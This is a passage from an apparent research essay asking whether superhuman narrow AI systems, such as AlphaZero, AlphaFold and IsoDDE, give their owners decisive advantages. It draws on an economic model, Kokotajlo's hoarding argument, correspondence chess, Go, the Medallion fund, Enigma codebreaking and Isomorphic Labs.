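Both arguments so far assume the lead can only shrink. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, models when a lead would grow instead. The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes general AI that can do any work a person can. Because it covers whole economies and general AI, it serves only as an illustration for narrow systems, but it defines the role of copying speed precisely.

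Let Δ*x* be the gap in the quality of the two blocs' technology, on a logarithmic scale, and Δ*z* the gap in how widely they have deployed it. The technology gap changes at the rate

d(Δ*x*)/d*t* = φ + λ_x Δ*x* + β Δ*z*

The term φ is a temporary head start. The coefficient λ_x is negative when imitation closes the gap and positive when better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The last term represents learning from use, and β measures how much wider deployment improves the technology.

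If the head start has ended and deployment makes no difference, the gap shrinks exponentially, with a half-life of ln 2 divided by the absolute value of λ_x. If λ_x is −0.14 a year, the half-life is 0.693/0.14, or about five years.

| λ_x, per year | Half-life | Gap left after one year | Gap left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 5 years | 87% | 50% |
| −0.30 | 2.3 years | 74% | 22% |
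| −1.39 | 6 months | 25% | 0.1% |

Sytsma's simulations draw λ_x from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so even at the fastest imitation rate they include, rivals take 2.3 years to halve their gap to the leader. This half-life is not directly comparable to a replication lag, which measures how long a rival takes to reach a fixed level, because the leader may still be improving. Still, outsiders closed the whole gap to AlphaGo Zero's three-day version in 7 to 16 months, which suggests that the simulated imitation rates are too slow for systems like it.

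Deployment has a similar equation. Better technology encourages wider use at a rate ρ, while saturation and imitation close the deployment gap at a rate λ_z. If both λ_x and λ_z are negative and computing hardware is plentiful, the leader still pulls away when

βρ > λ_x λ_z

The left side is the strength of a loop in which use improves the technology and better technology brings more use. The right side is the combined strength of the forces that close the gaps. When the left side is larger, any lead grows, however small.

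Faster copying makes this condition harder to meet. Sytsma bases the central estimate for λ_z on smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption. A four-year half-life gives a λ_z of −0.17. With a five-year half-life for technology, the product on the right is 0.024, and β and ρ need to be only about 0.16 each to exceed it. With a six-month half-life, the product is 0.24, and they need to be about 0.49 each. Sytsma draws β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1, so about 89% of draws would meet the condition in the slow case and about 42% in the fast one. A lead could therefore still grow under very fast copying if the loop is strong enough.

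Hardware complicates this, because a bloc cannot deploy more AI than its computers can run. The leader may then pull away in another way, by spending its higher income on hardware that lets it deploy more AI, learn more and earn more.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The gap eventually closed in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the scenario. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In the rest, the leader pulled away slowly and ended only about 30% richer on average.

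A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed, because the coefficients alone determine whether a gap grows or shrinks in the model. The head start affects only the gap's initial size.

The high share of extreme outcomes depends heavily on the assumed range for λ_x, more than 60% of which is positive. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ_x, meaning that AI sped up its own improvement. Another 80 reached it through the hardware loop, and only two through the deployment loop alone. Sytsma adds in a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that the model tracks income, not military or political power.

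For the narrow systems, β was probably close to zero, because AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 could both improve without users. When β is zero, the deployment loop cannot start, and a negative λ_x closes the gap.

The model leaves out the limits explanation because it assumes that better technology raises the productivity of the whole economy. A simple calculation can add it. If a system makes its owner ten times as productive at something that accounts for 0.1% of the economy, the logarithmic income gap is about 0.001 × ln 10, or 0.0023, so the owner's economy would be about 0.2% larger than its rival's even if the rival never caught up.

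### Kokotajlo's case for hoarding

An owner might beat the copiers by using everything others publish while publishing nothing itself. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage this way, even if progress was gradual and many projects contributed.

For example, suppose the world publishes 200 innovations a year, while a leading project makes 12 and its nearest competitor 10, and both keep theirs secret. After three years the leader can use 636 innovations, the competitor 630 and everyone else 600. The leader has produced a small fraction of the total but can use more innovations than anyone else, and its lead over the competitor grows by two a year. If having more innovations also helps a project make new ones, the lead grows faster.

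Kokotajlo then argued that a short lead could be enough. He estimated that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If AI sped up progress to 10 to 100 times its pace in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years would be equivalent to that 30-year lead. He did not expect leaks to speed up as much, noting that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world.

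In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo himself later called one of the key arguments "importantly flawed". A lead shrinks in calendar time when everyone speeds up. If a competitor is a year behind and all research becomes ten times as fast, the competitor needs only about five weeks to get to where the leader was. The lead is still worth one year of progress at the old pace, not ten. It stays a full year long only if the leader speeds up and the others don't, which is unlikely if most of the advances that speed up research are public. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible, but he now saw a strong force working against it.

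Hoarding also costs money. Christiano argues that a group usually does better by selling its technology, and that a project that refuses to sell has less to spend on research than competitors that do. Kokotajlo answered that investors and parent companies will cover losses for years, as Google's parent company was then doing for DeepMind. That is plausible for a few years, but the losses become harder to sustain if competitors' revenues are growing quickly. A project can also sell access to its system without revealing how it works.

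The limits argument is an objection to the historical step. Kokotajlo suggested that the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. But its tanks and aircraft would have needed fuel, steel and spare parts in quantities that the economy of 1910 might not have been able to supply.

Of the protein cases, Isomorphic Labs is the closest to the leader Kokotajlo describes, because it can use every open program and public database while keeping the method behind IsoDDE secret. OpenDDE did not match IsoDDE on unfamiliar drug molecules, so secrecy has protected some of the company's lead. It is too early to tell what the company will gain from that lead.

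### When owners give the lead away

Both explanations become harder to test because owners often ended their own leads, as DeepMind did by publishing its methods.

A system's low value to its owner can explain both why rivals copy it quickly and why it gives no decisive edge. An owner that expects little private gain from a system has little reason to keep it secret and may publish it for scientific credit, which lets rivals copy it quickly. Someone who sees fast copying and no decisive edge may then wrongly conclude that the copying prevented the edge.

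DeepMind and Isomorphic fit this pattern. They disclosed less about each successive system, from AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3 to IsoDDE, as the commercial stakes rose. But this is only one family of programs, and competition also increased over the same years, so it is weak evidence at best.

Low-value capabilities may also spread quickly because nobody guards them. A company is unlikely to pay for strict security, or sue former employees, to protect a program that plays Go. But a valuable capability attracts more imitators with more money. Horowitz's railroads, for example, spread quickly because they were so useful. It isn't obvious whether owners' tighter security or rivals' greater effort has the larger effect, so a short lag is poor evidence of whether a system is valuable.

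Grace doubts that owners treat selling versus hoarding as a strategic decision, and expects one option to be obviously better in most cases. Her example is a lone inventor of writing, who might have thought of keeping it secret to seize power. That would probably have been a mistake, since writing is of little use if nobody else can read it. AlphaFold 2 may be partly similar, since its predictions became more useful to everyone, including DeepMind, once thousands of biologists were testing them and building on them.

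### Observations that would separate the explanations

Both explanations predict the lack of a decisive edge, so its absence does not favor either one. They differ on what happens while a lead lasts and what changes when it ends.

| Observation | If copying removed the edge | If the skill's limits did |
|---|---|---|
| Some competitors have the system and others do not | Those with it gain much more money or power | Those with it gain little more, even if they are far better at the task |
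| A rival reaches parity | The owner's profits or market share fall | They hardly change |
| An owner stays exclusive for much longer than the conversion time | Its gains become large and keep growing | Its gains stay small or level off |
| Everyone gets the system | Users benefit greatly as a group, although none gains on the others | Users benefit little until other inputs improve |

Success at a task is different from power. A chess player with secret computer help could beat any unaided opponent, but could win at most the prize money and fame that chess offers. Both explanations could therefore be partly right. Equal access would explain why no player dominates chess, and the small prize would explain why dominating it would not have made anyone powerful.

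For the same reason, when every competitor has the same program, we can judge its value only by comparison, for example with the period before everyone had it or with a competitor who lacks it. The competitors could be evenly matched whether the program is very valuable to all of them or to none.

When a rival catches up, the owner of the original system loses its exclusivity while its staff and other assets stay much the same, so if its income falls soon afterward, exclusivity was probably worth something. But a company that was still years from selling a product had no income to lose, so unchanged income would fit either explanation.

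Long-lived secrets come closest to the imagined case of a permanent lead. If an owner kept a superhuman narrow system to itself for many years and still gained little, copying could not explain the small gain. Large gains would show that a narrow skill can be worth a great deal when rivals cannot get it. But owners try hardest to protect the systems they expect to profit from, so the secrets that last are probably more valuable than the systems that outsiders copied. Large gains from a secret trading program would therefore be much stronger evidence about trading than about what DeepMind could have earned by keeping AlphaZero to itself.

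## Competition when every player has a superhuman program

If fast copying cancels the value of a superhuman program, a player who has one should beat players who don't, and the advantage should disappear once everyone has one. Board games are a good test of this because skill at the task decides the result. In correspondence chess, every player has had access to strong engines for years. In professional Go, only some players may have had access to strong programs for a short period.

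### Draws in correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players can think for days about a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use any engine. The American correspondence league CCLA lists the wins and draws in the first 32 world championship finals, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the result of the 33rd.

| Finals | Years | Games | Games with a winner | Draws |
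|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1950–1984 | 1,059 | 663 | 37% |
| 11–15 | 1981–2002 | 562 | 322 | 43% |
| 16–20 | 1999–2011 | 560 | 222 | 60% |
| 21–25 | 2005–2013 | 633 | 204 | 68% |
| 26–30 | 2010–2019 | 680 | 82 | 88% |
| 31 | 2019–2022 | 136 | 15 | 89% |
| 32 | 2020–2022 | 136 | 17 | 88% |
| 33 | 2022–2025 | 136 | 10 | 93% |

Players now win normal games even less often than these figures suggest. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner, according to the Chess.com forum post *32nd iccf wc statistics*. Of the 120 games that did not involve him, 116 were draws. He may not have been outplayed even in the games he lost. In *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a US Chess forum member ran a couple of them through Stockfish and found that the final positions were even.

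In the 33rd final, all ten wins came about because Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died during the event. The other 16 players drew all 120 games among themselves, and ten of them share the title. By August 2026 the players in the 34th final had finished 54% of their games, "unfortunately all in draws!" (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd final on tie-breaks with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) attributes the draws mainly to the neural engines, Leela and recent versions of Stockfish. When he used such engines to check his own games from earlier decades, he found serious errors in almost all of them. The other reasons he gives are that most players can afford a powerful desktop computer and a database of millions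 of games, that online databases evaluate nearly every opening move, and that endgame tables give the correct result for any position with up to seven pieces.

The organizers have looked for ways to produce a winner. Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98% of games in many tournaments are now draws, and describes a trial of a scoring system devised by the Slovenian physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5–0 and a draw with equal material scores 2–2, but a player who ends a drawn game with more material gets 3–1. Another event imposes unbalanced openings, as engine tournaments do, according to the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*. The federation's rules committee also discussed a division without engines, but the idea failed to get majority support, according to Doren (2025) in *Report of the Rules Director*.

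### Equal access and near-perfect play

Draws became almost universal as engines improved, but equal access to engines does not produce draws by itself. Access was equal in 1950, when nobody had an engine, and 74% of the games in the first final had a winner. In the finals of 2005–2013, any player could buy a strong engine, yet about a third of the games still had a winner.

A simple model with invented numbers separates the two causes. Suppose a game is a draw unless exactly one player makes a losing mistake.

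| A's chance of a losing mistake | B's chance of a losing mistake | Games with a winner | A's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 50% |
| 2% | 50% | 50% | 74% |
| 2% | 5% | 7% | 51.5% |

The players are equally matched in the first two rows, but draws rise from 50% of games in the first to 96% in the second because the players make fewer mistakes. In the third row only A has an engine, which gives A a large advantage. In the last row B makes two and a half times as many losing mistakes as A but still scores almost half the points.

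The model assumes that correct play leads to a draw. *The future of chess* points out that nobody had proved this by 2023, but Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote in 1889 that all experts accepted it. Human results are consistent with it. In Steinitz's 1886 title match, 75% of the games had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), which gives these figures, attributes the change to modern players making far fewer mistakes. Carlsen and his opponents had prepared with engines but had none at the board.

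Matches between engines also fit the model. AlphaZero drew most of its 2017 games against Stockfish despite being clearly better. Unbalanced openings produce more wins, but those wins don't necessarily show which engine is stronger. In the Leela–Stockfish superfinal of April 2020, White won both games in seven of the openings, according to *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Those 14 wins are no evidence that either engine was stronger, because the openings favored whoever had White.

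Before neural engines, a player could still beat opponents who had the same programs by doing better research. In one of Edwards's games, the engines of the time recommended an endgame that was a draw despite the extra pawn. He had prepared a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. He thinks opportunities like this have nearly disappeared. Better hardware does not seem to help much either. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, one member believed that a finalist had a machine running 256 threads, many times more than an ordinary desktop. That finalist drew every game he played to the end.

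Copying therefore explains the lack of a decisive edge in correspondence chess, although rivals don't need an engine as strong as the best one, only one good enough to hold a draw. The sole owner of a modern engine in 1980 would probably have won most games, but today the owner of a slightly better engine gains almost nothing. This is not evidence about power outside chess.

### Who could train with Fine Art

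Go is a better test of unequal access because it normally has no draws, which can hide small differences between players. White's compensation for moving second normally includes half a point, so one side has to win.

Unequal access was most likely with Fine Art, Tencent's private program. It began playing on the company's Fox Go server in August 2016, and Synced (2017) reports that its opponents included professionals from China, Japan and Korea. It beat Park Junghwan, then Korea's top player, five games to one. From mid-February 2017 it won about 90% of its games against national and world champions. Foreign professionals could therefore play against Fine Art early on, but playing it online is different from being able to use it to evaluate any position.

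Sixth Tone reported that Fine Art became the official training program of the Chinese national Go team on 23 April 2018. Two years later, the Chinese Go association extended the arrangement for three years. In Wang's (2020) Xinhua report, *中国围棋队与人工智能“绝艺”再续新缘*, the association's president said that Fine Art supplied win rates and analysis and served as a coach and sparring partner. Ke Jie, a world champion, called its help crucial to his progress. Jiang Weijie, another world champion, said that everyone on the team trained with it, mainly to study openings, and that it was the strongest program available. The announcement called Fine Art the team's dedicated training AI but did not say whether foreigners could use the same version.

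If the team had a monopoly on superhuman training, it was very short. Facebook released ELF OpenGo on 2 May 2018, nine days after the arrangement began. On 11 May, another group at Tencent released PhoenixGo, which had just won a tournament that included Fine Art, according to Li and Lu in *微信团队开源围棋AI技术PhoenixGo,复现AlphaGo Zero论文*. A single tournament doesn't prove that PhoenixGo was as strong as Fine Art, but both open programs were good enough to teach any professional. Leela Zero was already available.

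Ordinary players may have had to wait a little longer for a convenient version. In February 2019, Facebook (2019) released a Windows version of its program to make it easier to train with, along with the program's analysis of 87,000 professional games. Korean professionals, meanwhile, had taken up Leela Zero. In the forum thread *Korean baduk league visit*, an eyewitness describes seeing them use it to analyze a game in progress at a Korean league match, as he had seen Chinese professionals do at another event. Korea also had a private program, Handol, which played leading Korean professionals in December 2018 but finished behind Fine Art ("Jueyi" in Chinese) in a competition the following August, according to Lee in *Korean AI 'Handol' VS Chinese AI 'Jueyi'*.

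The Chinese team may thus have had the best program for a year or more, while everyone else had weaker programs that were still superhuman. This probably mattered less than it sounds, because a professional who loses nearly every game to either program has plenty to learn from both.

### What title results can show

International titles are too few to reveal an advantage of this size. Suppose Chinese players had been winning 60% of major titles and that ten were played in the two years after April 2018. Without help from Fine Art, they would win six on average, but they would win at least eight about 17% of the time and at least nine about 5% of the time. A rise from six to eight would therefore be weak evidence that Fine Art helped. These percentages probably understate the role of chance, because they treat the titles as independent when one outstanding player can win several.

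The rankings don't show a large Chinese advantage. Asia Economy's *Did the Chinese Player Who Defeated Shin Jinseo Use 'AI Tricks'?* reports that Shin Jinseo, a Korean, was ranked first in the world continuously from 2019 to 2022, when Fine Art was the Chinese team's official trainer. Fine Art may still have helped the team, since Shin's exceptional talent could have outweighed its effect. A better test would compare how much Chinese team members and equally ranked players elsewhere improved, because it would use hundreds of games instead of a handful of finals.

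### How much professionals improved

Open programs made professionals in general better at Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used KataGo to judge professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play was fairly flat for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016–2017. The study also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not seen in earlier games, and linked the improvement to players trying more new ideas.

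*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that being able to use the programs mattered more than watching them play. It compared professionals' moves with an AI's in three periods: before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, from then until October 2017, and from October 2017, when the first open programs appeared, until March 2020. In the middle period, players could study AlphaGo's moves but could not use it to analyze their own. The gap between human and AI moves narrowed after players got open programs, which showed them an evaluation of each alternative move.

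The benefits were uneven even though anyone could download the programs. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured how much each of about 750,000 professional moves changed the player's estimated chance of winning. After the first public program came out, players made fewer mistakes, and their worst mistakes lowered their chance of winning by less. The improvement was largest early in the game. Younger players improved more than older ones, and in the version published in 2025, Choi, Kang and colleagues also found that less skilled professionals gained more than the best ones. Equal access therefore helped some players catch up with others, but players still differed in how well they learned from the programs.

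These studies share a weakness because they judge human moves against the moves an AI rates highest, and professionals had begun to imitate those moves, especially in the first 50 moves of a game, as *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) documents. A player who copies an opening the AI rates highest will score well even if the older opening was nearly as good. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) reports a change that imitation of openings cannot easily explain. It used KataGo to estimate how strongly control of each part of the board depends on the other parts. In games from 1980 to 2026, professionals sustained more strongly connected positions after AI arrived, closer to those in games between engines.

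Ratings would show little of this progress, because nobody's results change if every professional becomes 100 points stronger. The programs clearly helped professionals as a group, but wide access kept most of that benefit from giving any of them an advantage over the others.

### Carlsen and AlphaZero

The best-known early adopter in elite chess is Magnus Carlsen, who was world champion when DeepMind published AlphaZero's games. His chief assistant, Peter Heine Nielsen, credits AlphaZero with a part in Carlsen's outstanding results in 2019. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, Nielsen (2019) reports Carlsen saying that AlphaZero and the Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov had made him a different player. Carlsen's games show traces of this. *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* notes that a maneuver from an engine game also appeared in his game against Vincent Keymer at the Grenke tournament that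 year.

Carlsen did not need private access for any of this. His rivals could study the same published games and had been able to download Leela for free since 2018. If he gained an edge, it came from recognizing useful ideas sooner or applying them better. He had won the world title in 2013 and defended it twice before AlphaZero existed, and the London Review of Books' *The Grandmaster* describes him as relying less on computer preparation than his rivals. His 2019 results could owe more to his own ability than to AlphaZero.

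Nobody has measured how long his advantage lasted. It probably shrank quickly, because leading grandmasters now routinely prepare with neural engines, according to ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess*. A new opening idea also becomes public the first time someone plays it in a tournament. Rivals can then check it overnight with the same engines and have an answer ready for the next round.

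## Systems that stayed exclusive, and what their owners gained

In correspondence chess, everyone has the program, so it gives nobody an edge. With systems that stay secret, we can test how much a narrow skill yields when copying is slow or blocked. The hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies and the Allied codebreakers of the Second World War each kept such a skill to themselves for years, and Isomorphic Labs is trying to do the same. They needed very different amounts of time to put their skills to use.

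| Owner and capability | How the owner kept it exclusive | For how long | Time needed to use it | Main limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance: predicting short-term price movements | Secrecy, loyal staff and legal action | More than 30 years | Two weeks at most | How much money its trades can absorb |
| Allied codebreakers: reading German radio messages | Wartime secrecy | About five years | Often hours | The forces available, and the need to hide the source |
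| Isomorphic: predicting how drugs bind to proteins | License terms for AlphaFold 3, secrecy for IsoDDE | Since February 2026 for IsoDDE, with open rivals close on part of the task | Probably years | Laboratory work so far, then clinical trials |

### The Medallion fund

Jim Simons founded Renaissance in 1982 after a career in mathematics and codebreaking, according to The Economist's *A life’s rich tapestry*. He looked for patterns in market prices. The firm's Medallion fund holds thousands of positions at once, betting on some prices to rise and others to fall, and keeps none for longer than a week or two.

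Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*, reports that Medallion's annual returns before fees had a simple average of 66% from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. Those returns would have turned $100 into about $399 million over the 31 years, which works out at 63% a year compounded. The same $100 in the American stock market would have become $1,910. Of Dollars And Data, a finance blog, gives 62% before fees and 37% after for 1988 to 2021. An older Bloomberg profile gives 38.5% after fees from the end of 1989 through 2006.

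Most of the fund's profits have gone to Renaissance's own employees, so returns before fees better reflect what the capability earned. Two published sets of returns differ, though the fund's record would be extraordinary on either. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives a return of 25% after fees for 2016, whereas the figures Whyte cites are above 29% for every year from 2010 to 2018.

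Medallion's advantage on each trade was apparently tiny. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right 50.75% of the time. If every trade won or lost $1, that rate would earn an average of 1.5 cents per trade. The fund would still have about a 7% chance of being behind after 10,000 independent trades, but practically no chance after a million. Real trades are not independent, so the real risk is higher, but the example shows how a small edge can produce steady profits.

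Renaissance has kept its methods secret for more than three decades. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, told Whyte that ideas usually leave hedge funds with departing staff, and that Renaissance's staff stay because the fund is so profitable. The firm has also gone to court to protect its methods. A former investor said in a Fin24 profile (2016) that Renaissance's Medallion fund had managed to "fend off copycats". Harvey expected rivals to work out the algorithms eventually.

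### Why more money shrinks a trading edge

A price forecast is valuable only until the price moves, and trading on the forecast moves the price. Suppose a program predicts that a share will rise by 1%, and that every $10 million of purchases uses up a tenth of that gain by pushing up the price the fund pays. If the fund buys *x* dollars' worth, its profit is

*x* × (*e* − *kx*)

where *e* is the predicted gain per dollar and *k* is the gain lost per dollar for each additional dollar the fund buys. With these invented numbers:

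| Amount bought | Gain per dollar | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.9% | $90,000 |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $250,000 |
| $80 million | 0.2% | $160,000 |
| $100 million | 0 | 0 |

Profit peaks at *e*/2*k*, or $50 million. Beyond that point, extra money lowers the total profit as well as the percentage return.

A rival with the same forecast reduces the owner's profit even more. If two funds each buy the amount that earns them the most given what the other buys, each invests $33 million and earns about $111,000, less than half of what the original owner earned alone. With ten funds, each earns about $8,000. A trading firm therefore has a much stronger reason to keep its methods secret than DeepMind had with AlphaZero.

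Renaissance has behaved as this model predicts. It closed its Medallion fund to outside investors in 1993 and has paid out most of the profits since. The fund stayed at about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018. With returns of 29% a year, it would have grown roughly tenfold if investors had left their profits in.

Renaissance also runs two bigger funds that accept outside money. These earned 8.5% and 3.2% in 2018, while Medallion earned 76%, probably before fees. The gap shows that Renaissance could not simply apply its skill to any amount of money. It doesn't show exactly how far Medallion's returns would fall if it grew, because the bigger funds use different strategies.

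Medallion had made about $100 billion in trading profits by 2019, according to The Economist. Its owners turned some of that money into political influence. Mercer became a major donor to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and Simons gave heavily to Democrats. But Renaissance never came close to dominating finance. Copying can't be the reason, because the fund had a lead of 30 years and a conversion time of two weeks at most. The fund made its owners very rich, and then its gains leveled off because the market could not absorb more of the same trades.

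Medallion only loosely fits the definition of a superhuman narrow system. Its returns are far better than those of the best-known human investors. Bradford Cornell, the finance professor whose paper prompted Whyte's article, could not explain them and found no quantitative fund that had matched them for as long. Calvello (2020), in *The Medallion Fund Skepticism and a Failure to Comprehend*, objects that Cornell treats investing as an essentially human activity.

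Unexplained returns would be consistent with a superhuman program, but we can't tell from them how much the program contributed. Gregory Zuckerman, whose 2019 book made the returns public, also credits cheap borrowing, better data and unusually talented staff, and Harvey adds very low trading costs. The fund's record therefore measures the performance of a whole firm that kept improving its programs, unlike AlphaZero's match results, which measure a single program.

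### Codebreaking machines in the Second World War

The Allied codebreaking machines are a useful comparison, although they were not AI. They did one narrow task far faster than people could, their owners kept them secret, and commanders could use the results almost at once.

The German armed forces enciphered most of their radio messages with Enigma, a machine that replaced each letter with another using rotors and a plugboard. In the army and air force version, an operator chose three of five rotors and their order, which gave 60 arrangements. Each arrangement had 26³ = 17,576 starting positions. The plugboard swapped ten pairs of letters and multiplied the possibilities by about 150 trillion, for a total of roughly 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings.

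Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman then designed an electromechanical machine called the bombe. Codebreakers began by guessing a phrase that a message probably contained, such as the standard opening of a weather report. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so they could rule out any placement of the phrase in which one of its letters lined up with the same letter in the enciphered text.

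The bombe then tested each rotor position for contradictions. A test might start from the assumption that the plugboard connected A to K. Together with the guessed phrase, that assumption implied a second connection, which implied a third, and so on. If the chain ended by connecting A to R instead of K, the assumption was wrong. If every possible partner for A led to a contradiction, the bombe rejected the rotor position and moved to the next. It therefore never had to try the 150 trillion plugboard settings one by one. Setting up the machine and testing one rotor arrangement took about 20 minutes, so one bombe needed about 20 hours to test all 60 arrangements, and ten bombes needed about two hours. By the end of the war, Britain had about 200 bombes and the United States had built more than 100.

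British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read the German air force's main Enigma key almost every day from May 1940 until the end of the war, often within hours. From early 1944, the electronic Colossus machines also helped them read the German high command's teleprinter messages. German investigators suspected a leak several times but kept concluding that Enigma was secure. The British government kept the secret until the 1970s. A Soviet spy at Bletchley Park passed decrypts to Moscow, but the Soviet Union was then an ally.

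Using the information too freely could have given the secret away. Before attacking a supply ship whose route they knew from decrypts, the British often sent a reconnaissance plane for the crew to see, so that the Germans would blame the plane. They also left some information unused. Renaissance faces a similar constraint, since heavier use would weaken its advantage too.

### Disputes over how much codebreaking achieved

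Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran who became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, estimated that codebreaking shortened the war by at least two years and probably four. He reasoned that the Allies would otherwise have lost more shipping, taken longer to win in North Africa and postponed the Normandy landings, perhaps until 1946. He acknowledged that nobody can say what the Soviet army or the atomic bomb would have done in the meantime.

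That is a large gap in the estimate, because the United States had a usable atomic bomb by August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. If it had used the bomb to end a longer war in Europe, codebreaking would have shortened the war by months instead of years.

The military historian John Keegan argued in *Intelligence in War* (2003) that fighting strength usually matters more than foreknowledge. In one of his examples, decrypts gave the British commander on Crete a detailed account of Germany's plan to invade by air in May 1941, but Germany still took the island in less than two weeks. By one disputed account, the commander hesitated to move troops to the crucial airfield because doing so might have exposed the source, in which case the need for secrecy made the decrypts less useful.

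The war in the Atlantic is closer to an experiment, because the Allies lost this capability and later regained it. In the second half of 1941, they used decrypts to steer convoys around German submarines. The naval historian Jürgen Rohwer estimated that this saved roughly 1.5 million tons of shipping. In February 1942 the submarines switched to an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages again until December.

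The blackout was only one reason Allied losses rose steeply in 1942. The United States had just entered the war, and at first ships along its coast sailed without convoys. Germany also had more submarines, and its own codebreakers were reading many of the messages that directed Allied convoys, so the Allies did not have a monopoly on codebreaking at sea. When the Allies defeated the submarines in May 1943, they had decrypts again, but also better radar, more escort ships and aircraft that could cover the middle of the ocean.

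These doubts are about the size of the effect, and few historians deny that codebreaking helped a great deal. It probably gave its owners more power than any publicly known superhuman game or protein program has given its developers. The conversion time was very short because the Allies already had ships, aircraft and armies that could act on a decrypt the same day. Where they had too few of these forces, as at Crete, the same kind of information achieved little. This is evidence against a strong version of the limits explanation, in which narrow skill never brings much power, but it supports the weaker claim that the gain depends on what else the owner has.

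### Isomorphic Labs' money and partners

Open copies soon weakened Isomorphic's commercial control of AlphaFold 3, but only Isomorphic can run IsoDDE. Its drug designers use the system every day, and the company has told Scientific American that it does not plan to reveal how the system works.

Investors have put $7.1 billion into this position in one year. Isomorphic Labs announced $2.1 billion of new funding in May 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026) and another $5 billion in November (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). These were the year's two largest investments in a biotech company, according to Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, and the second came during a wider sell-off of technology stocks. pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) puts the company's estimated value at $50 billion. Isomorphic declined to give a valuation, according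 to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

Isomorphic also has research partnerships with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson that could be worth billions of pounds if their projects succeed. It added Merck two days after the November funding. According to Dow Jones' *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026), Isomorphic will supply molecular designs for a cancer drug, while Merck will supply data, test the candidates in the laboratory and in patients, and manufacture and sell any drug that results. The project therefore needs several things besides an exclusive design program, and Merck has most of them.

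Investment and partnerships show that exclusivity, or the expectation of it, can be worth a lot before a company has a product. But investment isn't profit, and the $7.1 billion doesn't measure the value of IsoDDE's secrecy, because investors may also be paying for Isomorphic's staff, its connection to Google and the chance of future breakthroughs.

### What has set the pace for Isomorphic

Isomorphic had not put any drug candidate into clinical trials by mid-November 2026, five years after its founding. *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the company was preparing for its first human trials. Demis Hassabis, who also leads Isomorphic, had said the trials would begin by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*,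 2026). He later explained that he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical tests, which had begun (Quartz, 2026). The November announcement mentions positive preclinical results for cancer and immune diseases, but no date for a trial.

Isomorphic hasn't reached clinical testing yet, so its delay so far has come from finding good candidates and testing them in the laboratory. Its president, Max Jaderberg, calls the encounter with real laboratory work "humbling" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI*). Insilico, a competitor, already had candidates in trials in China by January 2026 without access to IsoDDE. This suggests that having the best prediction program does not determine who gets to patients first, though the comparison is weak, since it covers only one competitor and the two companies may have chosen targets of very different difficulty.

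The later stages take longer. In written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Isomorphic Labs said that the industry takes an average of six years to get from choosing a disease target to having a drug candidate, and that AI could reduce this to months. Lichtenberg reports that a new drug typically takes over a decade in total, so more than four years would remain even if AI eliminated those six. Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at Novartis, expects AI to eventually save perhaps five years of discovery, but she sees no way to avoid human safety trials.

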